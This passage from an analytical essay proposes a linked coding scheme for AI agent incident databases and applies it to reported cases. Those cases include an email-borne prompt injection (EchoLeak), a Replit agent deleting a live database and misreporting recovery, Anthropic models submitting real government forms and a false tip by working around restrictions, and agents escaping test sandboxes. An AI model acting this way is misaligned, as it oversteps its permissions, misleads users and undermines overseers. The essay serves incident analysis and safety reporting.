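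Politano takes the causes from OWASP's agentic list, so some of them, such as rogue agents, are events rather than causes. A coder who gives "rogue agent" as the reason an agent exceeded its limits has recorded the same behaviour twice.

The event list has a similar problem. Politano separates two of its categories, "Unauthorized Execution" and "Autonomous Policy Violation", by whether an attacker was present. An event is unauthorised execution if hostile input redirected the agent, and a policy violation if the agent exceeded its boundaries without outside manipulation.

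Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files. The logs show the deletion, but nobody knows yet whether a document the agent read contained hidden instructions. The coder can't choose an event code until somebody finds the cause. If investigators find hidden instructions a month later, the event code has to change, although the agent's action was the same. Anyone counting deletions would also have to look in both categories. Politano's own conclusion, that the risk is the unauthorised action regardless of what triggered it, is a good argument against this rule.

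Another of Politano's rules works better. Data that leaves the organisation's trust boundary counts as "Data Exfiltration", and data that reaches an unauthorised person inside it counts as "Data Leakage". A coder can often tell from the logs where the data went, without knowing why the agent sent it.

A bank may still want to separate attacks from other failures, because its older loss records distinguish fraud by outsiders from fraud by staff. A separate field for the attacker would let the bank count all unauthorised payments, or only those involving an attacker, from the same records.

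### What existing forms record

The OECD's reporting framework covers consequences well. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reduces 88 criteria from four existing systems to 29, seven of them mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. Reporters can select several types of harm. Severity runs from "hazard" through "incident" to "disaster", so actual and potential harm share one scale. A case that did slight harm but could have killed many people fits at two points on it.

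The framework is weaker on causes. Its mandatory question about the AI system's role offers "direct cause", "contributing factor", "failure to act", "human error", "failure to comply with legal frameworks", and an option that combines overreliance and intentional misuse. These options describe different kinds of things. Reporters can select every option that applies, but the totals then overlap. Questions about the training data, the model and interactions between AI systems are optional. The framework has no coded field for the event or for confidence. Perset and colleagues accept that some users may need additional guidelines on causes.

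A template that Sidhu and colleagues proposed in 2026 comes closer to a linked record. Reporters are asked to describe what the system did or failed to do, without explaining the cause. Harms and suspected contributing factors have separate fields, and each field allows several answers. Reporters mark dates, numbers of people affected and economic damage as known, estimated or unknown. Initial, follow-up and final reports share an ID, so a cause can be added later. However, the description of the behaviour is free text, so somebody has to classify it before counting it. Reporters can select "unknown" for contributing factors, but they can't give a confidence level for each factor.

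Robotics offers a precedent for linking the axes. Thierauf and Scheutz's *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems* classifies failures of the underwater research vehicle Sentry by cause, condition and effect, using reports from about 450 dives. The condition covers what else was happening and when, and a separate question distinguishes correlation from cause. Two language models did the first round of coding and fully agreed on 264 of 387 multi-step categorisations (68%). The researchers settled the other 123 by hand.

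Some of the disagreement was about whether a dive had failed. In effect, GPT-4o coded the event, counting some dives as failures because something had gone wrong, while Claude coded the consequence, counting the same dives as successes because the vehicle had still met its goals.

### An illustrative record

The record below is an illustration modelled on ICD-11, not an existing standard. It has one primary event, and coders link the other codes to it.

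| Field | Question | Codes allowed | Link to the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary event | What did the agent do wrong, as an onlooker could see it? | One | None |
| Trigger | Did an outside party set off the failure, and by what route? | One or more routes, "no attacker" or "unknown" | Set off by |
| Mechanism | What fault or process inside the agent system produced the event? | Any number, or "unknown" | Due to |
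| Realised harm | What harm followed? | All that apply, or "none known" | Led to |
| Potential harm | What further harm could the event have done? | All that apply, or "none" | Could have led to |

The links have names because ICD-11's slash doesn't show whether one condition caused another. Another link, "preceded by", covers circumstances that came before the event but may not have caused it.

Each code has a confidence level of confirmed, probable, possible or unknown. For mechanisms, these levels require the same evidence as in the earlier scale. For the other fields, "confirmed" requires a direct record or demonstration, or agreement between the parties involved, and "probable" can rest on one party's account. For potential harm, the level describes confidence that the agent's action could have caused that harm.

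Coders and publishers follow five rules:

1. Each field answers one question. An event code can't mention an attacker or a harm, which rules out "External Fraud".
2. Coders add a causal link only when the evidence makes the cause at least probable. A possible mechanism stays in the record without a link.
3. Coders choose the primary event in a fixed order.
4. Every published count states its axis and the lowest confidence level it includes.
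5. When categories change, the database publishes a bridge table between the old ones and the new ones.

Under the third rule, the coder first lists every wrong action an onlooker could have seen, then keeps only those that changed or disclosed something outside the agent's own workspace. If none did, the coder keeps the whole list. The earliest remaining action is the primary event. If two happened in the same step, the coder takes whichever appears first in the published list of event codes. This tie-break is as arbitrary as WHO's for death certificates, but it doesn't depend on the attacker, the motive or the amount of damage.

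A bridge table shows how one set of incidents looks under both versions of a list. Suppose a bank replaces Politano's two event categories with categories for what the agent did, and staff code 100 incidents both ways:

| Old category | Unauthorised deletion | Unauthorised payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized Execution | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Autonomous Policy Violation | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

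An analyst can use the table to estimate figures for earlier years. If an older report lists 200 cases of unauthorised execution and 50 policy violations, the estimated number of deletions is 200 × 15/60 + 50 × 25/40, or about 81. The bank should also recode a sample of the older incidents after a major change, because the mix within each old category may have shifted.

### Three coded incidents

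The table applies the record to EchoLeak, the Replit deletion and the visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted. The confidence levels are in brackets.

| Field | EchoLeak | Replit deletion | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary event | Disclosure of internal data to an outsider, in a demonstration (confirmed) | Deletion of a live database (confirmed) | Unauthorised submission of forms to a government website (confirmed) |
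| Trigger | Email from outside the organisation (confirmed) | No attacker (confirmed) | No attacker (probable) |
| Preceded by | In one variant, a request to summarise an email thread (probable) | Empty query results (probable) | Practice form failed to load (probable) |
| Mechanism | Outside text and the user's instructions handled together (confirmed) | Direct access to live data during development (probable); no enforceable freeze (probable); reason for the destructive command (unknown) | Access to the live web during a test (probable); "persistence" (possible) |
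| Realised harm | None known (probable) | Temporary loss of some 2,400 records and disruption to the business (confirmed) | None known (probable) |
| Potential harm | Exposure of confidential data (confirmed); alteration of data (possible) | Permanent loss of the records (possible) | Officials' time spent on false applications (possible) |

The researchers demonstrated that EchoLeak could disclose data, but Microsoft and the National Vulnerability Database disagreed about whether it could alter data, so the record gives these two potential harms different levels. In the Replit case, the record lists the agent's false statement about recovery as a later event because the deletion came first and changed live data.

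The visa case is the hardest to code. "No attacker" fits the New York Times report, quoted in Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026), that the agents were "acting on their own". *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) links the submissions to practice environments that failed to load. That failure could plausibly have triggered the submissions, but the public evidence shows only that it came first, so it goes under "preceded by".

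The evidence is stronger for live web access as a mechanism, because the model couldn't have submitted a real form without it. After the incident, Anthropic switched off some live web capabilities and narrowed internet access for models being tested, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October disclosure to "persistence". *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) quotes the company's definition, that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given. This is a useful name for a pattern, but it mostly describes what the model did, so coding it as a confirmed mechanism would record the event twice, as "rogue agent" does in Politano's scheme.

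The false homicide tip would have the same event code as the visa applications, since in both cases a model submitted a form to a public authority. But the circumstances differed. Anderson reports that Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. Those instructions may have been the main fault, and an engineer who saw only the event code would miss this.

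The database also needs a rule for counting repeated events, because the visa case could count as one incident or twenty. One option is to group events that have the same operator and the same apparent fault, and that occur before the first repair, into a single record with a field for the number of occurrences. The visa case would then be one incident with 20 occurrences.

### Which counts each incident enters

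With the axes separate, the three incidents would enter these published counts:

| Published count | Axis | EchoLeak | Replit | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised disclosures | Event | Yes, as a demonstration | No | No |
| Unauthorised deletions | Event | No | Yes | No |
| Unauthorised submissions | Event | No | No | Yes |
| Failures through outside content | Trigger | Yes, as a demonstration | No | No |
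| Failures with no attacker | Trigger | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside text treated as instructions | Mechanism | Yes | No | No |
| Live access during development or testing | Mechanism | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of data | Realised harm | No | Yes | No |
| Exposure of confidential data | Potential harm | Yes | No | No |

Each incident appears in several rows but in only one event row, so the event counts add up to the number of incidents. The mechanism and harm counts may add up to a different number, because an incident can have several of either. Demonstrations should have their own subtotal, since their number depends largely on what researchers choose to study.

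A count limited to realised harm would include only the Replit deletion. The OECD's incident monitor makes a similar distinction. Its entry *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns* (2025) describes an agent that got past a test meant to block automated programs, which the monitor classes as a hazard because no harm had followed. By the same reasoning, EchoLeak and the visa applications would be hazards.

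### Objections to linked codes

Linked codes give coders more chances to disagree. In the Chinese ICD-11 pilot, coders got the whole expression right less often when it needed a cluster of linked codes. If two coders agree on each of five fields 85% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they agree on the whole record only 44% of the time (0.85⁵).

Most published counts use only one field, however, so the 85% matters more for them than the 44%. For example, disagreement about the mechanism does not affect a count of deletions. The 44% matters to researchers who study which mechanisms lead to which harms, because they need several fields to be right at once. The database should therefore publish agreement for each field and for the combinations that people use most.

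The time needed for coding is a harder problem to solve. Ten extra minutes per record would add about 250 hours for the 1,505 records that the AI Incident Database held in June 2026, or more than six weeks for one full-time coder. Coders in a hurry also leave things out, as many did in the Chinese pilot. Software can prevent coders from closing a record with an empty field, but some will then choose "unknown" just to finish. If the database publishes each contributor's share of "unknown" codes, its editors can at least see whose records to check.

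Companies may also prefer codes that make them look better. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into three organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The test environment's configuration gave them access anyway, after a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's later assessment also identified two problems in the model. Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

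A coder relying on the July account would have recorded only the configuration error, which reflects less badly on the model. Both accounts can be right, and the record can hold both mechanisms. In this case the company published the less flattering diagnosis itself and gave METR access to transcripts and employees, initially for eight weeks. Other companies may not do the same, so the database should keep the earlier codes and show whether the company or an outsider assigned each one, and independent coders should check a sample. Confidence levels help too, because a company that wants a favourable mechanism coded as "confirmed" has to provide the evidence.

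The most basic objection is that causal chains have no natural beginning. The Replit deletion happened because development work used a live database, and it did so because somebody designed the platform that way, perhaps to release it sooner. One could trace the causes further back, to the company's budget and its competitors. WHO's coders have the same difficulty when they trace a death back to a fist fight years earlier.

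The illustrative record partly avoids this by starting from the event and working backwards. Coders need only include faults whose removal would probably have prevented the event, and they can stop at the last one the developer or operator could have repaired. For Replit, they would stop at the shared database and the missing freeze. This boundary is a convention, and it leaves out commercial pressure that may matter to a regulator. Coders can also disagree about which event to start from. In the Hugging Face breach, the agents escaped to the internet before the break-in, and some coders might judge that the escape had already changed something outside the agents' workspace.

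### A short core with optional detail

Many of these costs depend on how much of the record is mandatory. The OECD framework requires seven of its 29 criteria, and a linked record could make a similar division:

| Field | Mandatory core | Optional detail |
|---|---|---|
| Event | One primary event | Later events and number of occurrences |
| Trigger | Attacker, no attacker or unknown | Route, and what came immediately before |
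| Mechanism | One or more broad groups, or unknown | Specific faults |
| Realised harm | Types of harm, or none known | Amounts and people affected |
| Potential harm | Only if no realised harm is known | Any other incident |

Every core code would still have a confidence level. Coders must record potential harm when the realised harm is "none known", because EchoLeak would otherwise look harmless.

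A short core should be more reliable as well as quicker. In the German test of ICD-11, agreement was far higher for four-character codes than for full ones, and it would probably also be higher for broad mechanism groups than for specific faults. But broad groups would be less useful to an engineer, who needs to know which boundary failed.

Optional fields have a different weakness because a blank doesn't mean "no". If 60 of 200 records give a route and 30 of those name email, the records show that at least 30 incidents involved email. They don't show that email was the route in half of all attacks, because coders may fill in the field mainly when the route is obvious. It is therefore best to use the core fields for counting and the optional ones for finding similar cases.

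Sidhu and colleagues propose that a company could file the core within days and add detail in a follow-up report. They note that the European Commission's form follows a similar sequence, with a likely cause given at first and the definitive root cause left to the final report.

### A test against a mixed list

A fairly small experiment could largely settle whether the linked record is worth the extra work. Twelve coders with similar experience would be randomly assigned to two groups of six. One group would choose a single label for each incident from OWASP's ten agentic categories, plus "other" and "unknown". The other would fill in the mandatory core. Both would get the same hours of training and the same public reports on 200 incidents, including some with no attacker and some with no realised harm.

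Each group would split into two teams of three, and each team would code all 200 incidents, or about 67 per person. The teams would not discuss any cases until the end. The researchers would then measure four things:

- Agreement: Krippendorff's α between the two teams in each group, for the single label, for each core field and for the whole core record.
- Time: the median number of minutes per incident, leaving out each coder's first ten.
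- Ranking: the share of category pairs that the two teams put in a different order. Ten categories make 45 pairs, so nine reversals would be 20%.
- Accuracy: for 50 incidents with an engineers' postmortem that the coders haven't seen, how often their codes match its findings.

With 200 incidents and raw agreement of around 75%, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 12-percentage-point difference between the groups. Differences in skill between coders would lower that chance, so it would be worthwhile to run a second round in which the groups swap methods and code new incidents.

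The researchers should also compare the rankings from the two methods. For example, they could compare the number of incidents the first group filed under goal hijack with the number the second group coded as having an attacker. If the first group had filed many of those attacks under tool misuse or privilege abuse, overlap between categories would be distorting the mixed list's totals.

They should set the standard for success before coding starts. A reasonable standard would be an α of at least 0.80 for the event and the trigger and at least 0.67 for the mechanism, fewer ranking reversals than with the mixed list, and no more than twice the coding time. If the single label did as well on agreement and ranking, the only argument for linked codes would be the extra information they hold. If the mechanism field fell below 0.67 even with broad groups, databases that rely on public reports should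 stop publishing mechanism counts and use the field only for searching.
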